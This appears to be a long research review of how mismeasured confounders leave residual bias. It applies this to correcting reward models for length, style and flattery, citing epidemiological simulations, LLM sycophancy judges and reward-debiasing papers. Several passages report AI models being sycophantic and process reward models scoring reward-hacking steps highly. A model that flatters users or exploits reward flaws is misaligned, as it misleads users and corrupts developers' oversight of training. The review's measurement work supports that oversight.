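Lee and colleagues used the scenario to argue that residual confounding may explain much of the association in real studies. None of the 15 studies they reviewed had corrected for it. The argument is more plausible for some studies than for others. In a study of 14-year-olds in Los Angeles, adjustment lowered the odds ratio from 7.78 to 1.75, which leaves 27% of the association on the log scale. If the recorded traits were the only confounders, error rates of just under 5% in both directions could explain the rest in a population like the one in the scenario. In an English study, adjustment lowered the odds ratio from 5.38 to 4.06,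 which leaves 83%. Explaining that remainder would take error rates of about 25%, or confounders the study did not record. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not review how accurately studies measure these traits.

### Where the 10% rule comes from

The same review repeats a warning that "even misclassification rates as low as 10% can prevent adequate control of confounding", which it attributes to *Misclassification in case-control studies with two dichotomous risk factors* (Tzonou, Kaldor and colleagues, 1986). That paper covers a narrower setting than the quotation suggests. It considers errors in two yes-or-no risk factors at once in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not. It also assumes that the errors in one factor are independent of those in the other.

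Whether a 10% error rate prevents adequate control depends first on how common the confounder is. If the confounder is only weakly correlated with the exposure, 36% of the confounding remains at a prevalence of 50%, as already calculated, but 93% remains at a prevalence of 1%.

The bias that remains after adjustment also depends on the strength of the confounding. At a prevalence of 20%, about 47% of the bias remains on the log odds ratio scale. If confounding alone produces a crude odds ratio of 1.1, the adjusted odds ratio is 1.05, which would concern few researchers. If it produces a crude odds ratio of 3, the adjusted odds ratio is still about 1.7.

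Adjustment remains incomplete when the exposure is also measured with error. If 10% of the teenagers in the vaping scenario also misreport whether they vape, the two groups become more alike and the crude difference in risk shrinks by a third. Adjusting for the trait still leaves 48% of this smaller difference.

*Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* gives a comparable figure for continuous variables. When error makes up 40% of the observed variance in the confounder, a harmless factor can appear to change the risk by as much as 30%. According to the formula, at least 40% of the confounding remains at that level of error, so a crude risk ratio of about 1.9 or less would be enough to produce the false effect.

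### Why larger samples produce more false findings

Even a small remaining bias can mislead a researcher who relies on significance tests. In *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, Brunner and Austin (2009) simulated 75 million data sets in which one variable affects the outcome and a second, correlated variable does not. They measured both variables with error, regressed the outcome on both measurements, and tested whether the second variable had an effect. With a 5% significance threshold, the test should find an effect in 5% of the data sets.

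The table shows how often it did so when both measurements had a reliability of 0.90, which Brunner and Austin say social scientists would consider impressively high. The real cause explains half of the variance in the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlation of 0.25 between the variables | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 250 | 6% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 83% |

(One version of the paper labels these columns 0.2 and 0.4, but the rates fit 0.25 and 0.75, which are the values in the paper's list of settings.)

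At a correlation of 0.75, only 18% of the confounding remains according to the formula, yet the test gives the wrong result five times out of six in samples of 1,000. A larger sample reduces the random variation that hides the bias but not the bias itself, as with the confidence intervals of Nab and colleagues. An auditor with 100,000 scored responses would therefore find almost any remaining bias statistically significant.

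Brunner and Austin also simulated yes-or-no variables, and the test gave a false positive in 983 of 1,000 data sets. The recorded confounder was wrong 40% of the time in both directions, so J was 0.2 and φ² was 0.04. Adjusting for such a poor record removes only about 3% of the confounding, which makes the result less surprising.

Another of their simulations produced significant results in the wrong direction. The confounder had a reliability of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.90 with the variable of interest, and it raised the outcome by one unit per standard deviation. The variable of interest lowered the outcome, but when its true effect was between 0 and about −0.76, the regression estimate tended to be positive, and for effects near zero it was usually significant. If an auditor's measure of quality were that unreliable, a stylistic feature that slightly lowers the reward could appear to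 raise it.

Something similar happened with Head Start, an American programme for children from poor families. Early analyses suggested that children who attended its shorter summer version did worse on an educational test than those who did not, even after adjustment for socioeconomic status. Critics pointed out in 1970 that the researchers had measured socioeconomic status with error, so the adjustment could not fully account for the differences between the groups. According to Brunner and Austin, later re-analyses that allowed for this error ruled out any harm. The remaining disagreement was over whether the summer version had helped white children.

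### Many weak confounders

So far, each example has had one confounder. In *The impact of residual and unmeasured confounding in epidemiologic studies*, Fewell, Davey Smith and Sterne (2007) simulated an exposure with no effect on the outcome and either two or four confounders, some measured with error and some not measured at all. When the confounders were uncorrelated, the false effect grew with the amount of residual and unmeasured confounding. Correlated confounders gave more complex patterns. Under assumptions they considered plausible, the false effects were as large as the effects that observational studies often report.

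A linear approximation shows how weak confounders can add up. Suppose a confounder has a correlation of 0.3 with the exposure, multiplies the odds of disease by 1.35 per standard deviation, and is measured with a reliability of 0.5. After adjustment, people in the top fifth of the exposure appear to have about 1.14 times the odds of disease of those in the bottom fifth. With four such independent confounders, the false odds ratio is about 1.85.

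Together, the four confounders cause slightly more than four times as much bias on the log scale as one does. In the formula, ρ² becomes the share of the exposure's variance that all the confounders explain together. This share rises from 9% to 36%, so the share of the confounding that remains rises from 52% to 61%.

Researchers often dismiss unmeasured confounding by calculating how strong a single missing confounder would have to be to explain their result. *Sensitivity analysis for the effects of multiple unmeasured confounders* (Groenwold, Sterne and colleagues, 2016) shows why this can mislead. In one large observational study, people with the highest intake of vitamin C had 0.48 times the mortality of those with the lowest, but randomized trials of supplements found no effect. To produce an odds ratio of 0.48 by itself, a missing confounder present in a quarter of the population would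 have to multiply the odds of death by seven and have a strong negative association with vitamin C intake. Researchers seem unlikely to have overlooked such a strong confounder.

Researchers could more easily overlook many weak confounders than one strong one. Groenwold and colleagues simulated 200,000 people with 28 measured confounders, based on data from a study of British women, and added 25, 50 or 100 unmeasured ones. Each unmeasured confounder changed the odds of high vitamin C intake and of death by 1% to 25% per standard deviation. With enough of them, the bias was substantial even though each was weak. Correlations between them made a large difference. For example, the sum of 50 independent variables with a variance of 1 has a variance of 50, but if every pair has a correlation of 0.15, the sum has a variance of about 418. The simulation is close to a worst case, because all the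 unmeasured confounders pushed the estimate in the same direction.

If the unmeasured confounders are correlated with the measured ones, adjusting for the measured ones also removes part of the bias from the unmeasured ones. If the two are independent, the adjusted estimate can stop changing as the analyst adds more measured confounders, which falsely suggests that no confounding is left. A developer could make the same mistake by correcting a reward for length, then formatting, then flattery, and stopping when the estimated weight on quality stabilizes.

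### A genetic study with no confounding to leave behind

A simulation by Avery, Monda and North (2009) in *Genetic association studies and the effect of misclassification and selection bias* seems to contradict all the findings above. They tested whether errors in recorded smoking and medication use would distort the estimated effect of a genetic variant on heart attacks. They used simulated data for 1,741 unrelated people in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. In some runs, they randomly changed the recorded values for 0.5% to 25% of people. In others, the chance of an error depended on whether a person smoked, or on both smoking and heart attacks.

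None of these errors biased the estimate. Even when 30% of smokers had the wrong record, the average change in the log odds ratio was 0.001, compared with a true value of 0.389.

This is because neither smoking nor medication use was associated with the variant, so neither was a confounder. The odds ratio was 1.47 both with and without adjustment for them. Randomly changing a quarter of the smoking records would leave about 80% of any confounding by smoking uncorrected, but there was none in this study. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that their covariates were not true confounders and say that race and study centre might be. Developers whose spurious attribute is correlated with quality therefore cannot rely on this result.

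*The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports simulations in which the confounder is correlated with the exposure. Measurement error in the confounder caused substantial bias at moderate correlations, but the spread of the estimates across runs stayed about the same, so an analyst could not have detected the bias from it.

### Errors that hospitals had a reason to make

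Most of these simulations add errors at random, and the simulated people never change their behaviour in response to the adjustment. They therefore cannot show what happens when the errors are strongly correlated with the outcome or when someone benefits from them, though real hospital records give some idea.

*Differential misclassification of confounders in comparative evaluation of hospital care quality* (Di Martino, Fusco and colleagues, 2014) compared how often 540 Italian maternity units performed caesareans on women who had never had one. A fair comparison has to adjust for medical reasons to operate. One such reason is that the baby's head is still high at term, which auditors can seldom verify from the medical record.

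The median unit recorded this diagnosis in 0.9% of deliveries, but 27 units recorded it in more than 16%, and one recorded it in 70%. About 63% of those 27 were in Campania, where the regional government had decided in 2007 to pay only for caesareans that a risk factor justified. One Campanian hospital recorded no cases in 2005, but by 2010 it recorded the diagnosis in 26% of all deliveries and 53% of caesareans, while the national rate stayed at about 2.5%.

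Di Martino and colleagues infer that some hospitals added a diagnosis of high head afterwards to justify caesareans. They had no corrected records to prove this because the health ministry had not yet released the results of its validation studies. A real high head also makes a caesarean more likely, so a higher rate of the diagnosis among caesareans is not evidence of false coding by itself. The sharp rise in a few hospitals while the national rate stayed flat is better evidence.

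The errors lowered the adjusted caesarean rates of the hospitals that made them. All 27 units had very high crude rates, but some fell below the national average after adjustment because the records overstated their patients' need for the operation. When Di Martino and colleagues removed the diagnosis from the adjustment, the rates of nearly all 27 units rose, in most cases to around their crude values. Removing it made little difference in a random sample of units that did not overuse the diagnosis.

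The residual-fraction formula does not apply here, because the true error rates are unknown and the errors depend on both the hospital and the type of delivery. Leaving out the diagnosis probably gave a fairer comparison of the 27 units than adjusting for it. Di Martino and colleagues warn that this may not be a lasting solution, because hospitals could start overusing a different diagnosis.

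## Experiments with confounders predicted from text

The errors of a classifier that reads text are rarely random, unlike those in most of the epidemiological simulations. Researchers have used tweets and restaurant reviews to test adjustment for confounders predicted by such classifiers. Others have measured how often language models agree with people about flattery and similar attributes, and their results provide realistic error rates for the residual-fraction formula.

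### Predicting a city from tweets

In 2017, Landeiro and Culotta trained a classifier to predict from tweets whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. If most New Yorkers in the training data are men, the classifier learns to treat words that men use more often as evidence of living in New York. It then makes more mistakes on groups of users in which gender and city are unrelated.

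Landeiro and Culotta drew samples from 6,000 users, evenly split by gender and city, and varied how strongly gender and city were linked in each sample. They inferred each user's "true" gender from the name on the profile and left out users with ambiguous names.

To adjust for gender, they added it as an input when training the classifier. They then made two predictions for each new user, one as if the user were a man and one as if she were a woman, and averaged them according to how common men and women were in the training data. A model that is told the user's gender has less reason to rely on gendered words, so their weights shrink. On test data with only a weak link between gender and city, this raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives that the classifier finds, and 1 is a perfect score.)

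Landeiro and Culotta then changed some of the gender labels at random. They measured how much F1 varied as the link between gender and city shifted from training to test. A small spread in F1 means the classifier has stopped relying on gender. When the gender labels were barely better than chance, the spread was 0.071, which can stand in for no adjustment. The third column shows how much of the improvement from adjustment was lost, calculated from this figure. The last column gives the residual fraction from the earlier formula, for correlations between gender and city from 0 to 0.7.

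| Wrong gender labels | Spread of F1 | Improvement lost | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.028 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.037 | 21% | 19–32% |
| 10% | 0.052 | 56% | 36–52% |
| 15% | 0.056 | 65% | 51–67% |
| 20% | 0.062 | 79% | 64–78% |

In both columns, a 10% error rate undoes about half of the adjustment, though the comparison is rough because the spread of F1 is not a regression weight.

### Two repairs, and where they fail

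In practice, a developer would have to predict gender as well. The best gender classifier in the study had an F1 of 0.784 and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Adjusting for its labels gave a spread of 0.064, almost the same as with 20% random noise, so in this case errors from predicting gender from text did about as much harm as random ones.

One of the two repairs Landeiro and Culotta tried, confidence thresholding, drops every training example whose gender the classifier predicts with low confidence. This removes many wrong labels, but with a threshold of 90% it also removed about half of the examples.

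Correlation matching keeps all the examples. It estimates the true correlation between gender and city from the observed one and the classifier's error rate, then changes gender labels until the observed correlation matches the estimate. When the two genders are equally common and the classifier is equally accurate for both, the estimate is the observed correlation divided by Youden's J. With 20% errors, J is 0.6, so an observed correlation of 0.3 implies a true one of 0.5. (The published algorithm starts with the labels the classifier is most confident about, although its stated aim is to change likely mistakes first, which would require the opposite order.)

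The table shows the spread of F1 for gender classifiers of different quality.

| F1 of gender classifier | Labels used as they are | Thresholding at 75% | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| 0.519 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.092 |

With the best gender classifier, matching worked almost as well as it did with the true genders. Landeiro and Culotta put the cut-off for matching at an F1 of about 0.65. In their results, matching still helped at 0.645 and did harm at 0.557, so the cut-off is somewhere between those two values. Thresholding barely helped even with the best classifier, and it did harm at an F1 of 0.702.

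The paper does not explain why matching fails with poor classifiers, but there are two likely causes. One is the division by J. If a classifier is right 55.7% of the time, J is about 0.11, and dividing by it multiplies the observed correlation by almost nine. If the estimated accuracy is two percentage points too high, the multiplier becomes 6.5, and if it is two points too low, 13.5.

The other likely cause is that matching uses the city to decide which labels to change. Suppose 350 of 500 New Yorkers are men, compared with 150 of 500 Angelenos. A classifier with 56% accuracy labels 262 of the New Yorkers and 238 of the Angelenos as men. To match the true correlation, the algorithm has to relabel 88 New Yorkers as men and 88 Angelenos as women. The gender label then partly records the city, which the main classifier is supposed to predict, so the error is differential.

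In a second data set, Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether 4,084 Twitter users smoked, again with gender as the confounder. When the link between gender and smoking was the same in training and test, adjusting for gender lowered F1 by about five points, whether they used the true genders or matching, because adjustment discarded a useful clue. Removing length from a reward similarly reduces accuracy if longer answers really are better.

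### When the classifier predicts the exposure

Wood-Doughty and colleagues studied a misclassified exposure rather than a misclassified confounder. They used 4.7 million Yelp reviews to estimate whether a positive rating makes other users more likely to mark a review as useful. The confounder was whether the reviewer had already received at least two such marks. They hid the ratings, predicted them from the words of the reviews, and compared each resulting effect estimate with the one from complete data.

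The matrix method, which uses the classifier's error rates to recover the true counts, gave erratic results. In a second set of experiments with a larger vocabulary, it was generally worse than treating the predictions as correct, though better than discarding every review without a true label. Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute the problem to dividing by small probabilities estimated from a small training set. On synthetic data, the text classifier was almost perfect, so it left little error to correct.

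The poor performance may also have a simpler cause. The paper uses Pearl's formula, which needs the probability of each classifier output given the truth, but it defines its error rates as the probability of the truth given the output. If the code follows the printed definition, some of the poor performance comes from this mix-up and not from the matrix method.

They had more success when only some of the ratings were missing. A model predicted the missing ones from the text, the confounder and the outcome, and they averaged the effect over 20 random draws from its predictions. This gave the best results overall. A version that predicted the ratings without using the outcome did about as well on synthetic data but worse on Yelp reviews.

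*Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviewed studies that used text to measure confounders and listed the effect of classifier error on causal estimates as an open problem. Only one of the 13 applications in its table used trained classifiers to measure the confounders. Most used word counts or topic models, whose errors are harder to measure because there is no true label to compare them with.

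### Training with uncertain group labels

Researchers face a related problem when they try to make classifiers fair or stop them from relying on spurious features. Their methods require a group label for each example, and the researchers often have to predict that label.

In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to predict from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They required the classifiers to identify high earners of each race about as often as high earners overall. With the correct race labels, this requirement raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%. They then changed 10 to 50% of the race labels at random. The classifiers still met the requirement for the groups as labelled, but violated it more for the real groups as more labels were changed.

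They also proved that if labelling errors leave a group's size unchanged and affect at most 10% of its members, the classifier can miss the requirement for the real group by at most ten percentage points. Two training methods that guard against the worst case allowed by the error rates met the requirement for the real groups on average at every noise level, but they made more prediction errors, especially when many labels were wrong.

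Predicted probabilities can work better than yes-or-no labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) modifies a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, so that an example with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 70% of a member. In one test, the model had to detect toxic online comments without relying on whether they mention a religion, race or other identity. Accuracy in the worst group was 58% with ordinary training, 69% with the original method and true group labels, and 74% with predicted probabilities. On a set of bird photographs, it was 91.0% with predicted probabilities, 88.0% with predicted yes-or-no labels and 90.7% with true labels.

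Predicted probabilities can beat true labels because, according to Ghosal and Li, some examples are ambiguous, such as a photograph that shows both land and water, and a yes-or-no label hides this. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that replacing a flag with a probability leaves the ranking of corrected rewards unchanged. That finding applies when every flagged response gets the same probability, whereas Ghosal and Li's classifier gives each example its own.

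*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) addresses errors in the labels that a classifier learns to predict. Many methods that retrain only a network's last layer are sensitive to such errors, so the paper's method corrects each label using the labels of similar examples. For a reward model, the equivalent would be correcting raters' mistaken choices.

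### How well language models detect flattery

Since these early experiments, developers have largely replaced purpose-built classifiers with general language models that follow written instructions. Researchers usually check these models' labels against human labels and report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

For yes-or-no labels that agree better than chance, φ is at least as large as kappa, and the two are equal when the judge and the people flag the same number of responses. The residual-fraction formula therefore implies that at most 1 − κ² of the covariance between reward and attribute remains, provided the human labels are correct and the judge's errors are nondifferential. The same limit applies to graded scores with a common version of weighted kappa, if the reward rises linearly with the attribute.

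Four studies report suitable figures. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect five ways of protecting a user's self-image, including emotional validation and hedging. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also uses GPT-4o, to detect whether a response takes the user's side in a moral conflict. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how language models use stored memories about a user, and *FIGS* (2026) grades sycophancy in longer conversations.

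| Source | Agreement with people | Covariance left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | over 83%, kappa 0.65 or more | at most 58% |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | 81.5%, kappa 0.63 | at most 60% |
| *PersistBench* | 78%, kappa 0.54 | 71% |
| *FIGS*, validation set | weighted kappa 0.75–0.82 | at most 33–43% |
| *FIGS*, test set | weighted kappa 0.63–0.68 | at most 54–60% |

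These figures suggest that a correction based on such a judge often leaves more than half of the covariance. GPT-4o is an old model, but the 2026 judges in *FIGS* did only slightly better on the test set. For a correction, the drop from the validation set to the test set raises the limit on the remaining covariance from about 40% to nearly 60%. *FIGS* treats the test result as a sign that the judges are reliable, because people agree with each other no better.

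The *PersistBench* figures come from only 50 responses. People labeled 31 of them sycophantic. The judge flagged 25 of those 31 and 5 of the other 19, so its sensitivity was 81% and its specificity 74%. With so few responses, the true residual fraction could easily be anywhere from 50% to 91%. If only a tenth of responses were sycophantic, the residual fraction would be 88% for a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity.

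### Common attributes and disagreeing people

High prevalence also raises the residual fraction. Cheng and colleagues checked their judge on samples in which half of the responses were flagged, but some of their attributes are much more common in language models' answers to open-ended questions. The judge flagged 53% of these answers for suggesting only indirect action, such as ways of coping, 76% for emotional validation, 87% for hedging, and 90% for accepting the user's framing of a problem.

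Suppose the judge is right 83% of the time both when it flags a response and when it does not. The correction then leaves 57% of the covariance for indirect action, 64% for emotional validation, 74% for hedging and 78% for accepting the framing. When nearly every response has an attribute, even a few errors can make it hard to distinguish those that have it from the few that do not.

The human labels also contain errors. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, pairs of annotators agreed 75.2% of the time, while the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 81.5% of the time. If half of the responses had the attribute and the annotators made independent errors, each annotator was right about 85% of the time and the majority about 94%. The judge's real accuracy would then be 86%, and the residual fraction would fall from 60% to 49%. But annotators may also disagree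 because they understand sycophancy differently, in which case there is no single true label.

Definitions of sycophancy differ between tests too. Cheng and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the models they tested with ELEPHANT, but it had ranked as the most sycophantic on an earlier test, SycEval. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) attributes the contrast to what the tests measure. SycEval mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, while ELEPHANT measures protection of their self-image. A developer who corrects a reward with an accurate judge of one kind of sycophancy could therefore leave the other kind uncorrected.

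Judges also often confuse different kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) prompted language models to be sycophantic in one of three ways, to avoid sycophancy, or to answer normally. GPT-4o-mini then predicted from each response which instruction had been given. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. It correctly identified 92% of the responses written to avoid sycophancy, but mistook one kind of sycophancy for another 51% of the time.

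### Errors that depend on the response

The residual-fraction formula assumes nondifferential error, but several findings suggest that this assumption often fails. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two language models to label whether an AI tutor had been sycophantic. Their labels differed in 530 cases, and the researchers judged the tutor sycophantic in 520 of them, so almost all the errors in these cases were misses. The misses were concentrated in responses that mixed reassurance, hedging and correction. Good teaching often contains the same mixture, so a model could miss more sycophancy in good answers than in poor ones.

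The researchers also checked 100 cases in which the judges agreed and found 10 where both had missed sycophancy. Such shared errors undermine the methods that use two classifiers in place of human labels.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested how easily a language model's judgement changes. They repeatedly asked which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, keeping the plans the same and changing only the prompt:

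- Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the results by up to 28 percentage points.
- Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder moved them by 85 points.
- Adding that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed a plan moved them by about 13 points compared with an unknown name.

The 85-point change may not be an error, since an activist could reasonably disagree with a founder. The rewording and the famous names are better evidence of unreliability. But the preliminary paper tests only one pair of plans, and a choice between two similar plans may be easier to sway than a judgement about obvious flattery.

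A developer normally uses the same judge prompt for every response, so its wording can change the judge's sensitivity and specificity without making the error differential. But a famous name appears in only some responses, and if raters also like such names, the judge's error is related to the reward.

Suppose a judge checks responses for a confident tone, and none of them has one. Half of the responses cite a famous expert, which adds half a point of reward and raises the chance that the judge wrongly flags a response as confident from 10% to 22%. The flagged responses then score about 0.11 points higher on average than the unflagged ones, and the developer could mistake this for a bonus for confidence.

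Changing the judge can affect the judgment as much as changing the prompt. Camuffo and colleagues gave six language models the same choice 20 times each. One model chose the first plan every time, while another chose it 15% of the time.

### Accurate judges and misleading comparisons

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that a more accurate annotator can produce a worse estimate. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which a language model reads patients' notes to find side effects, so the errors are in the outcome. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. An annotator that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. A second was 94% accurate but missed 25% of the side effects in treated patients and only 1% in the others, and its estimate was 0.37. A third, also 94% accurate, missed 3% in treated patients and 30% in the others, and its estimate was 1.43.

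This ranking may not hold when the errors are in a confounder. In the auditor's earlier example, the weight on quality should be 1 but is 1.4 without adjustment. Suppose the flattery classifier has the same error patterns, with good answers in place of treated patients. Adjusting for its flags gives a weight of 1.23 with 15% random errors, 1.18 with the second pattern and 0.98 with the third. The two systematic patterns leave less bias than the random errors, partly because they produce no false flags.

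Yang and Wang's warning applies more directly when a developer compares how often two language models are sycophantic, because the judge's label is then the outcome. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) makes such a comparison. An automatic judge found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations in which users sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude Opus 4.7, after training on examples of relationship advice, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving such advice.

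Anthropic acknowledges that the grader, a version of Claude, may miscategorize conversations, and says that staff checked a small subset by hand. The post doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Assuming few false flags, grading errors alone could explain the whole improvement only if the grader caught half as large a share of sycophantic conversations from the new model as from the old one. That difference is larger than the one in Yang and Wang's second pattern, which would make two true rates of 20% appear as 19.8% and 15%.

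The missing error rates matter more if a developer wants to use such a grader to correct rewards. Suppose that it flags 9% of conversations and its sensitivity is 80%. The developer cannot tell from the flag rate alone whether its specificity is 95% or 99%. At 95%, about 5% of the conversations would really be sycophantic, and the correction would leave 65% of the covariance. At 99%, the true rate would be 10%, and the correction would leave 31%.

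Yang and Wang also compared annotators on real data. In a trial of a literacy programme, human graders found an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. When eight language models graded the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the human one came from a model whose grades had a correlation of 0.65 with the human grades, not from the model with the highest correlation (0.73). In a study of Russian television news, two of the eight models reversed the sign of the original result.

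### Correcting with a human-labelled sample

Statisticians have since developed methods that use a human-labelled sample to correct estimates made with machine labels. Yang and Wang cite two examples, prediction-powered inference (2023) and a framework by Naoki Egami and co-authors (2024). In the simplest case, a developer wants to know how common flattery is among 10,000 responses, and a classifier flags 18% of them. People label a random 500 and find flattery in 10%, while the classifier flags 18.4% of the same 500. The classifier's estimate is 8.4 percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting 8.4 points from 18% gives a corrected estimate of 9.6%.

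This works even if the classifier's errors depend on quality or reward, because the developer measures their total effect directly. The classifier makes the estimate more precise if it agrees closely enough with the human labels. Otherwise, the developer gains little over using the 500 human labels alone.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar choice in studies that replace human participants with language models. Many researchers show that a model's answers match people's in one setting, then use the model's answers without correction in another. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a check cannot rule out systematic bias in the new setting. The same reasoning applies when researchers validate a flattery judge on personal advice and a developer then uses it on answers about code.

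## Experiments on corrected reward models

Six recent papers test ways to remove the influence of length, flattery or similar attributes on a reward model. They show how much sensitivity to an attribute remains when developers measure it exactly, look for it inside the reward model, or train the model to ignore it. None of their main experiments varies the accuracy of the attribute labels and measures how much bias remains in the reward, so none directly tests the residual-fraction formula.

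### Length, measured exactly

The simplest correction for length is a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount of reward per character. Locally weighted regression fits a curve to the reward model's own scores to estimate how average reward changes with length, then subtracts that estimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also fits a curve, but uses it to train a less biased reward model.

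*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares the penalty and the regression on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy part of the test, and the worse response has it in the hard part. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both parts, so the gap in accuracy is a rough measure of how much style affects the reward. The table shows this gap in percentage points for two public reward models. The last row shows Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which the next subsection describes.

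| Correction | FsfairX | GRM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| Length penalty | 22.8 | 32.8 |
| Locally weighted regression | −20.4 | 2.6 |
| Neuron intervention | 39.9 | 38.6 |

The penalty of 0.001 points per character was too small to close the gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons for either model. The regression almost closed it for GRM but overshot for FsfairX, which then got 80% of the hard comparisons right and only 60% of the easy ones. The regression probably overshot because it attributes to length everything that varies with it, including quality and formatting. Errors in measuring length cannot explain the result.

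FsfairX's overall accuracy was 71.3% before and after the regression, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed that the bias had reversed.

### Attributes located inside the reward model

Shinoda and colleagues' own method changes the reward model's internal computation. They measured five attributes of each response: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, and pieces of bold text, and the proportion of words it shares with the prompt. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons (single units of the network) whose activity correlated most strongly with each attribute, and fixed those neurons at their median activity.

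The counts contain no errors, but a neuron is an imperfect indicator of length, and other neurons can carry the same information. The method reduced the gap on RM-Bench by 6% for GRM and slightly widened it for FsfairX. Results on RewardBench, another test of reward models, were similar. FsfairX's accuracy went from 95.1% to 95.3% when the better response was longer, and from 77.9% to 78.0% when it was shorter. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method, unlike the other two, does not trade accuracy on one kind of comparison for accuracy on the other. That is largely true, but by these measures it removes little of the bias. They suggest that the number of neurons may matter, since their tuning procedure selected about 21,000 neurons in GRM and only 1,900 in FsfairX.

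Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, did not start from a list of attributes. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, and looked for whatever made wrong steps score highly. Their method has three stages:

1. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only some of which are active at a time.
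2. People label steps as "reward hacking" if they are wrong but have a high score, and as normal otherwise. A t-test, which compares the averages of two groups relative to their spread, then picks out the features whose activity differs between the groups.
3. To correct the score of a step, the method sets the chosen features to a range of values, rescores the step each time, and averages the scores according to how common each value is in the data.

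To explain the idea, Song and colleagues assume that the unwanted feature is present half the time, but their method estimates the frequencies from the data.

The paper does not report an error rate for the hand labels, and there is some reason to doubt them. Two solutions presented in the appendix as examples of reward hacking are correct as printed. One finds the distance between the foci of a hyperbola (2√5), and the other finds a coefficient of a polynomial (−256). The accompanying text describes a false claim that two lines are perpendicular and a missing minus sign, but neither mistake appears in the solutions. The figure may simply show the wrong examples.

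Even with perfect labels, a feature that is active in all high-scoring steps, including good ones, could pass the t-test, because reward-hacking steps differ from normal steps in having high scores as well as in being wrong. Some features will also pass by chance. The autoencoders have eight features for each dimension of the model's hidden representation, so a model with 4,096 dimensions has 32,768 features per layer. About two of these would exceed the threshold (a t-statistic of 4) even if none were related to the labels.

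Song and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose between candidate solutions. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K, two sets of math problems. Intervening on the chosen features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average, while intervening on random features had almost no effect. That reduction is small for a step like the paper's main example, a contradictory pair of inequalities that scored 0.973. Because the method overwrites the activity of the chosen features, the corrected score cannot depend on that activity. But the paper includes no test of whether the score still responds to the phrases or style behind those features.

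### Editing the last layer

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the last layer of the reward model, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden representation. They first train an encoder with one output for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For length, they use differences in word count as labels, along with rewrites that make a response longer or shorter. For each output, they then find the direction along which the hidden representation varies with it, and reduce the reward's dependence on that direction. The paper's description of the method gives no error rates for the confidence and sycophancy labels.

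Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, and from 33% to 51% on a test built from human comparisons in which style and preference conflict. The original models did worse than chance on the second test, so style was probably misleading them, and the edits removed much of that effect. But accuracy does not show how much sensitivity to style is left, since a model that guessed at random would score 50%. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the edit that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on other data by more than a set amount, rather than aiming for zero sensitivity.

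Random label errors affect this kind of edit much less than they affect subtraction. Suppose a developer finds the direction for flattery directly from a classifier's flags. If the error is nondifferential, the flags covary with each part of the hidden representation J times as strongly as true flattery does, so the direction is the same as with perfect labels. A full-strength edit then makes the reward uncorrelated with both the flags and true flattery. With enough data, this works even if the classifier is poor, but subtracting a fitted slope leaves a fraction 1 − φ² of the covariance, however large the sample. Subtraction uses the flag to decide which responses to correct, whereas the edit uses the flags only to find a direction and then applies the same change to every response.

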